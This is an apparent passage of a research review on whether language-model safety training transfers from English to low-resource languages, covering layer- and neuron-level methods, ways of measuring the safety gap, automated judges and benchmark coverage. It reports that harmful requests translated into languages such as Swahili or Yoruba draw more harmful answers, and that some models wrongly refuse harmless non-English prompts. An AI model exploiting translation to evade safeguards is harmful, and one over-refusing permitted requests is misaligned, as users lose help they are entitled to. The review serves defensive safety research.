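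Next, they freeze the model and train a small network to label requests as harmful or harmless from the hidden states at the chosen layer. They then train the model to respond to the network's output. When the network flags a request, the system adds a short instruction to refuse, and the model learns to follow it through KTO, a preference method that uses individual answers marked good or bad rather than pairs of answers. LASA therefore relies partly on a probe that keeps running after training. It does not test English-only training, because the training examples are in English, Chinese and Korean.

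Yang and colleagues compared LASA with six standard training methods on the same three languages. The table shows two of the six, KTO without the added network and ORPO, which was the strongest of the six for Qwen. Each figure is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o, averaged over two prompt sets, MultiJail and a translation of HarmBench. Of the four languages, only English was in the training data.

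| Model | Language | Original model | KTO | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Javanese | 10.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 52% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 52% | 22% | 25.5% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 6.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Javanese | 17% | 8% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bengali | 39.5% | 19.5% | 13% | 10.5% |
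| Qwen2.5 7B | Swahili | 71% | 65% | 50.5% | 19% |

Ordinary training on the three better-resourced languages already carried over well to Javanese and fairly well to Bengali, so LASA's advantage in low-resource languages comes almost entirely from Swahili. The judge, GPT-4o, was also least reliable in Swahili. Yang and colleagues checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found it was right in 80% of cases in Swahili and at least 95% in each of the other nine languages. Still, its errors would have to differ a lot between methods to produce a gap as large as the one in Qwen.

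The choice of layer matters. With the small network at Llama's last layer, the average rate over ten languages was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for KTO alone. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the method did worse than KTO alone when it used a layer where the languages diverge.

LASA appears to do little harm to the models' ordinary abilities. On a multiple-choice exam, Llama's score stayed at 65% in English and rose from 48.5% to 50% in other languages, and Qwen's scores also rose. Results on mathematics and conversation changed little. But these benchmarks don't measure how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, so some of LASA's success in Swahili could come from flagging too many requests, as with CREST.

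LASA also did worse when a request only implied its meaning. On prompts written partly in emoji, its rate of harmful answers was 3% when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced and 11% when they did not. ORPO's rates were 3% and 4%.

### Shared safety neurons

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for the shared part of refusal in individual neurons, which they define as single rows or columns of the attention matrices. They score each neuron N by how much the model's output changes without it:

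I(N) = average over x of ‖M(x) − M₋N(x)‖

M(x) is the model's output vector for input x, and M₋N(x) is the output with the neuron switched off. For each language, the method selects the top 3% of neurons in each layer on 802 harmful queries paired with refusals. It then removes any that are also in the top 3% on 1,000 harmless tasks, since these probably handle language in general. This removes over 90% of the selected neurons, and the rest are the language's safety neurons. Those that are also safety neurons in English are called shared safety neurons.

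Switching off Qwen3-8B's safety neurons raised its average rate of harmful answers on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful prompts, from 15.6% to 41.5%. Switching off the same number of random neurons gave a rate of 15.4%. Switching off only the safety neurons shared across languages raised the rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6%. Sharing these neurons therefore also lets harmful changes made in one language spread to others.

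Much of what makes Llama 3.1 8B refuse in languages other than English may lie outside the shared neurons. Switching off those neurons raised the rate outside English by only 6 points, from 34.3% to 40.7%, while switching off all safety neurons raised the average over all languages by 37 points. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that other languages have no defence of their own and rely strictly on the English neurons is stronger than these results support.

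To strengthen the shared part, the researchers translated the 802 English queries and their refusals into other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. They trained the model on all the versions together but updated only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's weights. They also repeated the training with one language left out. The table shows rates of harmful answers for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

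| Language | Original model | Trained on this language and others | Trained on the other languages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7% | 1.1% | – |
| Chinese | 7.9% | 0.7% | – |
| Thai | 16.0% | – | 5.4% |
| Afrikaans | 23.4% | – | 3.1% |
| Korean | 30.4% | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Nepali | 41.3% | – | 10.3% |
| Bengali | 69.3% | 3.3% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement in Bengali and Korean remained when those languages were left out of the training data. Bengali and Nepali are related, so each may have benefited from training on the other. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) applies a similar approach to pathways through the model instead of single neurons. It also leaves out one language at a time, including Hungarian, and concludes that transfer depends more on which parts of the model the training changes than on how many.

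Training on the English queries alone, one of the most direct tests of whether refusal training carries over from English, made two models safer and a third far less safe. On AdvBench-x, the average rate over seven languages fell from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.6% to 12.2% in Qwen3-8B, but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and colleagues argue that what the model learns from English stays tied to English unless the data includes other languages. That explains a lack of improvement better than it explains why Gemma became less safe.

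The translations probably account for much of the success. Training random neurons on all the languages still lowered Llama's rate on AdvBench-x to 5.2%, compared with 0.2% for the selected neurons. The selection mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where the rate was 9.6% with random neurons and 1.1% with the selected ones.

Training all of Llama's weights brought its rate down to 0.3%, nearly as low as with the selected neurons, but full training can damage ordinary ability. Gemma's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 79.0% to 12.9% after full training but was 79.4% after training only the selected neurons. A score below the 25% expected from guessing suggests that the full training run broke something basic, so a more careful run might have lowered the score much less.

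### Languages that do not reach the shared layer

Training at a shared layer cannot help if a language's sentences never arrive there in a usable form. Yang and colleagues accept this condition, and their own data illustrates it. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, they compared each model's score on a Swahili exam, m, with the small network's accuracy at telling harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones. The accuracy followed the curve

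accuracy = c(1 − a·e^(−bm))

with a, b and c fitted to the data. It rises quickly as a model's Swahili improves, then levels off. The fit is very close (R² = 0.988), but three adjustable constants can fit a handful of models easily. LASA should therefore do little for a language that the model barely understands. The two models in the LASA table averaged 43% and 44% on exams in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, well above guessing.

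Oppong and colleagues, who found weak refusal signals in four African languages, think the problem is more general. LASA's results are evidence against this for Swahili. In Qwen2.5 7B, Oppong and colleagues found almost nothing of the English direction in Swahili, yet LASA cut harmful answers in Swahili from 71% to 19% in the same model without any Swahili safety data. The model's middle layers must therefore contain some usable information about harm in Swahili that Oppong and colleagues' measure missed. LASA was not tested on Twi, Hausa or Amharic, so the objection could still hold for those languages.

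If a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in a low-resource language but represents the difference in another place than it does in English, a developer could try to align the two. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) computes a transformation that maps hidden states of harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the patterns that lead to safe behaviour in English. A formula gives the transformation directly, so the method needs only a few harmful and harmless examples and no gradual training. It could correct a shift or rotation between languages, but it cannot add a distinction that the model never made.

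*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead has the model learn from its own outputs, without needing new answers in the target language. It reports good results in ten languages, only four of which were in the training data, and finds that other methods leave Swahili and Javanese poorly protected. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, some ordinary methods worked well for Javanese, so success in a given language also depends on the model and training data.

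A model that barely understands a language needs to learn more of it before safety training can carry over from English. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) start with models fine-tuned on instructions in a low-resource language, then replace or blend some of their layers with those of an English safety model. The combined models gave less harmful answers on MultiJail and performed about as well as the originals on general tests. Combining the models requires no further training, but building the low-resource model requires enough text in that language.

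## How large the safety gap is, and how to measure it

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion, that English-built safety tools protect speakers of low-resource languages, by sending a model equivalent requests in two languages and comparing the answers. They don't need to look at hidden states. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) and *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) both found that chat models of the time gave unsafe answers far more often in low-resource languages than in English. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer studies disagree about the size of the gap and sometimes about its direction.

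### Defining the gap

The safety gap for a language is a difference between two shares, both measured on equivalent harmful requests:

gap = share of safe answers in English − share of safe answers in the other language

If a model answers safely 95% of the time in English and 80% in Tajik, the gap is 15 percentage points. A negative gap means the model is less safe in English.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) computes the same difference from rates of harmful answers. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba, a gap of 23 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap was −7 points in Yoruba and −1 in Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, had a gap of −35 points in Yoruba because it understands the language poorly, so the negative gap doesn't show that the model is safer in Yoruba.

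The gap compares totals, so it hides what happens to individual requests. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 requests:

| | Safe in both languages | Safe only in English | Safe only in Tajik | Unsafe in both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 65 | 5 | 20 | 10 | −15 |

Model A is equally safe in both languages, yet 10 of the 80 requests it handles safely in English (12.5%) get an unsafe answer in Tajik. Model B is clearly less safe in English than in Tajik, but 5 of the 70 requests it handles safely in English (7%) also get an unsafe answer in Tajik. A study limited to requests handled safely in English will therefore find failures in almost any model, whatever the gap between the languages. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can get a safe answer once and an unsafe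 one the next time.

The ten requests that are unsafe in both languages are also a safety problem, but language does not cause it. They raise the unsafe rate equally in Tajik and English, which leaves the gap unchanged, so the Tajik rate alone is a poor measure of cross-lingual transfer.

### Bad answers and wrong refusals

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4's answers to malicious prompts in lower-resource languages were more often harmful and less often relevant. The first effect widens the measured safety gap and the second narrows it, since an irrelevant answer doesn't help anyone do harm.

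*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. On the 25 requests for copyrighted text, the model seemed safer outside English because it could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five languages, or 9.3%. The rate was lowest in Tagalog (6.7%) and highest in Swahili and Bengali (10.7%).

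The same model complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests in the 14-language test by Wang and colleagues. Different prompts may account for some of the difference, but the two tests also measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, including confused ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used a small version of Llama Guard to look for unsafe content, and it may have missed some because Llama Guard doesn't officially support Yoruba. The true share of harmful answers in Yoruba could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

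Studies of refusals also need to count safety refusals separately from answers that cite difficulty with the language. Nawal and colleagues did this when they gave models web pages in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Among commercial models, safety refusals fell from 49.1% with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones, while 9.0% of the answers about translated pages cited language difficulties. Counting those answers as safety refusals would have turned the fall into a small rise.

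A model can also keep its unsafe rate low by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models in English and 11 other languages on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and only 69.5% in Turkish, even though Turkish is better resourced than Bengali. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Both models serve non-English speakers worse, but a gap computed only from unsafe prompts would show this only for Llama.

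### Separating the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They used the 315 prompts of MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues had published in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and scores of 4 or 5 counted as safe.

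Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Whether a pupil answers a question correctly depends on how able the pupil is and how hard the question is. Here the model takes the pupil's place, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Four of the other terms are the quantities that Zhang and colleagues want to separate, and the remaining two are adjustments.

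| Term | What it measures | What it varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | Model |
| β | The prompt's hardness in English | Prompt |
| γ | The language's overall difficulty | Language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| δ | How much more or less robust this model is in this language | Model and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | Prompt |

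In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and an English prompt has β = −0.5 and α = 2. The model answers safely with probability σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95%. The next table repeats the calculation for the same prompt in Swahili, with invented values and γ = 0.3.

| Case | δ | τ | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 95% |
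| Swahili, ordinary prompt | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0 | 88% |
| Swahili, prompt with its own gap | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 50% |
| Swahili, model more robust there | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 − (−0.2) = 1.7 | 97% |

The second and third rows have the same model and language, so a developer who sees a 50% failure rate on this prompt should look at the prompt before retraining the model. The last row shows how a model can be less safe in English, which happens whenever δ is larger than γ + τ.

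The data alone cannot determine all of these values. If every prompt were harder in Swahili, raising γ once or raising τ for every prompt would give the same predictions. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their τ close to zero, and used a statistical assumption that pulls most other τ values towards zero. The 40 prompts don't solve a similar problem with γ and δ. Adding 1 to Swahili's γ and to every model's δ for Swahili changes no prediction, so the method's assumptions determine whether poor results are attributed to Swahili being hard or to all the models being weak in it.

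### Where the prompt-specific gaps come from

Even after the method adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, 34% were harder in Swahili, and 17% to 27% were harder in each of the other seven languages. This supports the usual expectation that low-resource languages do worse, though Bengali did no worse than the better-resourced languages by this measure.

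Some of the largest gaps come from translation errors in the test. One MultiJail prompt asks about hot-wiring a car, but the Bengali version asks about warming a car. Answering the Bengali question is not unsafe, yet only 43% of the answers counted as safe. Another Bengali prompt mistranslates illegal drugs as medicine. The dataset was supposed to be natively translated, but when native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations, they found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable problems, or 11% in total.

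Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters mainly for outliers. But the outliers affect another of their findings, that the largest gaps concern physical harms such as theft and weapons. The hot-wiring prompt, in different languages, accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest, with an average τ of 4.0. Without the seven hot-wiring gaps, that average would be about 2.1, slightly below the 2.2 for discrimination, which the paper cites as an abstract harm with small gaps. The average for weapons, 2.7, would still be a little higher than both.

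The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a request that sounded less threatening in their language. GPT-5.2 rated the wording of 45 of the 315 English prompts as mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the asker's credit card, and a model that refuses to answer gets a higher safety score even though the refusal makes no one safer.

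Language seems to matter less in these models than a reader of the 2023 papers would expect. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation without any data from one language and then predicted answers in that language, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.94 when they held out random answers. The model and the prompt were therefore enough to make fairly good predictions in an unseen language. Predictions for an unseen model family were worse (0.834), and a simple table of average rates for each prompt and language scored higher than the equation in that test (0.863).

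In low-resource languages, more prompts also got a mix of safe and unsafe answers over the ten attempts. A test that uses each prompt only once will therefore be noisiest in the languages where people know least about model safety.

### Models that are less safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe rate was highest in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so these are not 22 independent results. Of the 16 base models, six were least safe in English.

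The reversal matters most for Grok. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was about 3% across all ten languages, so its reversal is a difference between small numbers. Grok's unsafe rate in English was 22.0%. Among its non-reasoning versions, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

Grok might seem safer in Bengali only because it fails to understand the question, as Aya 101 does in Yoruba. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label answers that showed a failure to understand the language, then recomputed the rates without those answers.

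| Language | Answers showing a failure to understand | Unsafe rate | Unsafe rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction hardly changes anything, so outright incomprehension cannot explain the reversal, but partial incomprehension still might. Under the labelling instructions, any refusal of a harmful request counts as genuine, even if the model recognised only one alarming word and refused because it couldn't follow the rest. Testing Grok on harmless prompts in the same languages would show whether it also refuses more of those.

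Another possibility is that the prompts work best in the language they were written in. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the pattern recurred on XSafety, another set of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. That is not very strong evidence, because XSafety's versions in other languages are machine translations. For GPT models, the direction of the gap also depended on the test. Eight GPT configurations were least safe in English on XSafety but not on MultiJail, where GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

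The reversal also occurs among open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers open models in up to 60 languages, finds that Llama is most vulnerable in English. Olmo complied with none of the harmful English requests in one test set but with 13.7% of the translated ones, so its English score did not predict its behaviour in other languages.

Nobody has yet explained why some models are less safe in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. For instance, a model trained on English examples to be as helpful as possible could be more cautious in Bengali if that training transfers weakly. The reversal would then be another failure of cross-lingual transfer, but one that improves safety.

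### Seventy-nine languages

A much broader evaluation points the other way. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a test of ten models on prompts in English and 78 low-resource languages, with more than 210,000 answers. That works out at roughly 270 prompts per model and language. Unsafe answers rose by up to 25 percentage points outside English, and the models fell into four groups:

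| Group | Rise in the unsafe rate outside English |
|---|---|
| High vulnerability | 20–25 points |
| Moderate | About 15 points |
| Small | 6–9 points |
| Flat | Under 6 points, with high unsafe rates in every language |

The gap should always be reported with the underlying rates. For example, the models in the flat group have the smallest gaps in the table because they are also unsafe in English.

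Languages from the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families had 60–90% higher odds of an unsafe answer than low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 20%, the rate for these families would be about 29–32%. Word order made no difference, and Welo Data attributes the pattern to how much data each language family has.

A paper from October 2026, apparently on the same evaluation, reports that between 21.9% and 44.4% of the requests that models had handled safely in English got unsafe answers in other languages. This rate does not measure the size of the safety gap, since the same kind of rate was 12.5% for Model A, which had no gap. The ranking of models by this rate was also unstable, which may be partly because the rate is based on a different set of requests for each model. Difficult requests count only for models that handle them safely in English, which gives those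 models more chances to fail in translation.

Translation is the main confound. Commercial systems translated every prompt, and people checked only samples. Machine translation tends to be worst for the languages with the least data, so it could produce some of the pattern across language families without any difference in the models' safety. An automated grader scored the answers, and Welo Data reports that it agreed closely with human experts but gives no figure. The company, a division of the translation firm Welocalize, sells multilingual safety evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the result. That interest is a reason to want independent replication with published translations and grades, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

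### Whether the two studies conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. The rate of unsafe answers in another language, among requests that a model answered safely in English, cannot be negative, so it cannot show a reversal like Grok's. Even a model that is safer in every other language than in English would get a positive figure.

But Welo Data also reports ordinary differences in unsafe rates, and all four of its groups have higher unsafe rates outside English. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in more than a third of configurations. The choice of languages probably explains some of this. The smaller study's only low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers and reasonable machine translation. The set of 78 includes languages with much less training data for models and translation systems.

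The models tested also matter, because most of those in Zhang and colleagues' study had unsafe rates below 12% over all languages, which leaves little room for a 20-point gap. Some of Welo Data's prompts were "controversial" or safe rather than harmful, and graders can disagree more about answers to those. Both studies draw prompts from MultiJail, so the test questions are a less likely cause.

So both results could be right for the models and languages tested. Together they suggest that the choice of model affects the size of the gap at least as much as the choice of language, and that commercial models have small gaps in the larger low-resource languages. The gap is probably wider for the smaller languages, but it is unknown how much of Welo Data's 25-point gap would remain with good translation.

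### A joint test by government institutes

Government institutes ran a smaller test with far more human checking, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute led participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated over 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the machine translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's instructions.

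The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B and reported their results only as Model A and Model B. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. In every language, the rate was within about 10–15% of the English one.

Those differences reflect more than safety, because an off-topic answer can also count as unacceptable. Annotators found invented or meaningless text more often in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. One Telugu answer about whether a man was someone's parent switched into English and described an American actress, which makes it a bad answer but not a failure to refuse.

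The gap also varied with the kind of harm. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, English scored worse than other languages, about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category, more than the average difference between languages.

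When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, their content really differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, annotators judged similar answers differently. Most languages had few annotators, and the results come from a single run, although repeated runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

### How reliable automated judges are

Most of the newer studies above rely on automated judges for their main results, so a judge that works less well in some languages can create or hide a gap. Let u be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports an unsafe rate of

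q = s·u + f·(1 − u)

Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in each. If it catches 90% of unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the measured unsafe rates will be 19.6% and 13.6%. The model would appear 6 percentage points safer in Telugu, even though it is equally safe in both languages.

The joint test compared a third language model's verdicts with those of the human annotators. They disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. For Japanese, the disagreement between the model and the annotators was larger than the gap the test was meant to measure.

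Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One user, for example, asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would require. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the act. In Cantonese, the judge also tended to accept answers that encouraged wrongdoing, as long as they contained no detailed steps.

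Disagreement did not follow the amount of text available in a language. Swahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement, while French and Japanese, which have far more text, were among the six with the most. Korean and Farsi were also among those six. Vij and colleagues note that answers in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. A judge may find indirect refusals harder to tell from compliance, although that wouldn't explain the disagreement in Telugu or Mandarin. The low figure for Cantonese is not comparable with the others because its test set left out attempts to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language whose test set included them.

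The judge that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-5.2, did better, agreeing with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of 300 answers. But the sample had only 30 answers per language, and native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali ones. For Swahili, where agreement was perfect, the evaluators relied on Google Translate. In the LASA study, by contrast, human checks found GPT-4o right in only 80% of Swahili cases. Agreement among three different judges was lowest in Javanese and Bengali. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised one Grok configuration's unsafe rate from 28.8% to 32.7% and one GPT-4o mini configuration's from 6.6% to 9.7%. Changes of that size would not undo Grok's reversal unless they fell mostly on one language, but they could easily change the sign of a gap of two or three points.

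Judges also do worse when harm depends on context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites work by de Wynter and colleagues in which language models graded text in 28 languages and had trouble with subtle content such as microaggressions and bias.

A tester can correct for much of this if native speakers grade a sample of answers in each language. The sample gives estimates of s and f, and the formula can then run backwards:

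u = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the Telugu example, this corrects the reported 13.6% to (0.136 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or 20%. The sample has to contain enough unsafe answers to estimate s. If 10% of answers are unsafe, 30 graded answers contain about three, so checks the size of those by Zhang and colleagues are too small to correct the rate for a single language.

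## What English-built evaluations leave out

A safety test measures a model only in the languages and on the harms it includes. All the prompts in MultiJail, for example, began as English prompts. A model that does well on MultiJail could still respond unsafely in Tajik, which isn't one of the test's ten languages. The model could also respond unsafely in Bengali, which is included, when a user raises a danger that the original English prompts don't cover.

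Shared representations could in principle make up for languages missing from an evaluation, but not for harms missing from it. If a model represents meaning, harm and refusal alike in every language, a developer could test it in English and a few others and infer how it behaves in the rest. But even if the model represents every Hindi sentence exactly as it represents the English translation, a developer whose English test contains nothing about caste learns nothing about how the model treats caste in either language.

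### The languages researchers test

Most safety research covers English alone. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading society for language technology. They found nearly 300 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded 28% as off-topic. There were 5 more English-only papers than other papers in 2020 and 83 more in 2024, although papers on other languages also became more common. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English.

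Smaller languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages and so has little room to explain any one result. About half of the English-only papers never name the language they study, so readers can easily mistake an English result for a general one. The search terms probably missed some relevant work, such as papers on hate speech that don't mention safety. A lot of multilingual research has also appeared since 2024.

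Developers' own reports had a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which people try to get bad answers out of a model. Developers may test more than they publish, but Yong and colleagues also note that red-teaming mostly covers the languages used in fine-tuning. Models pick up other languages from stray text in their training data, so people can use a model in a language its developer never meant to support and never tested.

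Published tests cover few low-resource languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks. Seven of the 27 that test safety focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that test general ability. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because the review included the ability benchmarks as methodological reference points, not as a representative sample. The review also defines low-resource broadly enough to include Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers.

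Mustafa and Wu find that Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent, but *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* lists Qorgau, a safety test in Kazakh and Russian, and three benchmarks for African languages. One of the three measures refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, another tests models against African safety policies, and the third tests truthfulness.

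That review screened about 1,500 records, partly with a language model, and kept 50 studies. It considered only studies written in English, and its African list omits AfriHate, a hate-speech collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages. So there are more than three African resources, though still few for a continent with so many languages.

### Translated, localised and native prompts

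A translated prompt keeps the English request and changes only the words. A localised prompt also changes the names, institutions and idioms, as when native speakers rewrote harmful prompts in more natural Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. A native prompt is written in the language from the start, and its author decides what counts as dangerous.

A Hindi translation of an English prompt about stealing someone's Social Security number still refers to an American number. A localised version replaces it with Aadhaar, India's national identity number. Both versions are still about identity theft, like the English original, so neither tests how a model responds to prompts about caste.

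Reviewers disagree about how much localisation achieves. CultureGuard, a safety dataset in nine languages, makes substitutions of this kind before machine-translating the result. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes the dataset as culturally grounded, while Mustafa and Wu object that it keeps a Western list of harms. They are right that swapping one identity number for another adds no new kind of harm, but the swap makes the prompt realistic, which matters if models respond differently to documents their users have.

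Of the 37 benchmarks, only two are entirely translated, eight are fully native, and 25 mix native, translated or machine-generated text. One type can dominate the mix. For example, about 77% of PolyGuard's training examples are machine translations.

Careful work can remove most translation errors. LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages, combines machine translation with rewriting by a language model and corrections by people. This reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Harmful text is harder to translate, because the translator may itself have safety training. SafetyBench, another test, first used ChatGPT to translate its questions, but ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. SafetyBench then switched to a commercial translation service and dropped the category of sensitive topics, because the Chinese and English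 answers to political questions differed too much.

Even a perfect translation of an English evaluation can't add harms that the original lacks. IndoSafety identifies seven kinds of harm specific to Indonesia, including distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy, and content about regional separatism or supernatural beliefs. None of the seven is in the standard lists of harms used by MLCommons, an industry consortium, or by Llama Guard. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand, some about good manners during power cuts or the difference between zakat, the obligatory Islamic alms, and voluntary charity.

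Single words can also have offensive regional meanings. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western values. A detector that has learned only the word's meaning as a fruit has no basis for flagging the insult.

It is harder to say how much worse models do on local harms. ChatGPT failed on 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese test that draws on values such as harmony and benevolence, but on only 1.6% and 3.1% in two other Chinese tests. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that models can pass translated tests and still fail on local values. But the FLAMES prompts are also more adversarial than those in the other two tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture.

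A model's safety can also vary with the form of a language. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Yet 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks do not account for dialect or for mixing languages in one sentence, which many people do every day. Ignoring this can also cause false alarms. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which filters meant to block text that is statistically unusual for a model blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages.

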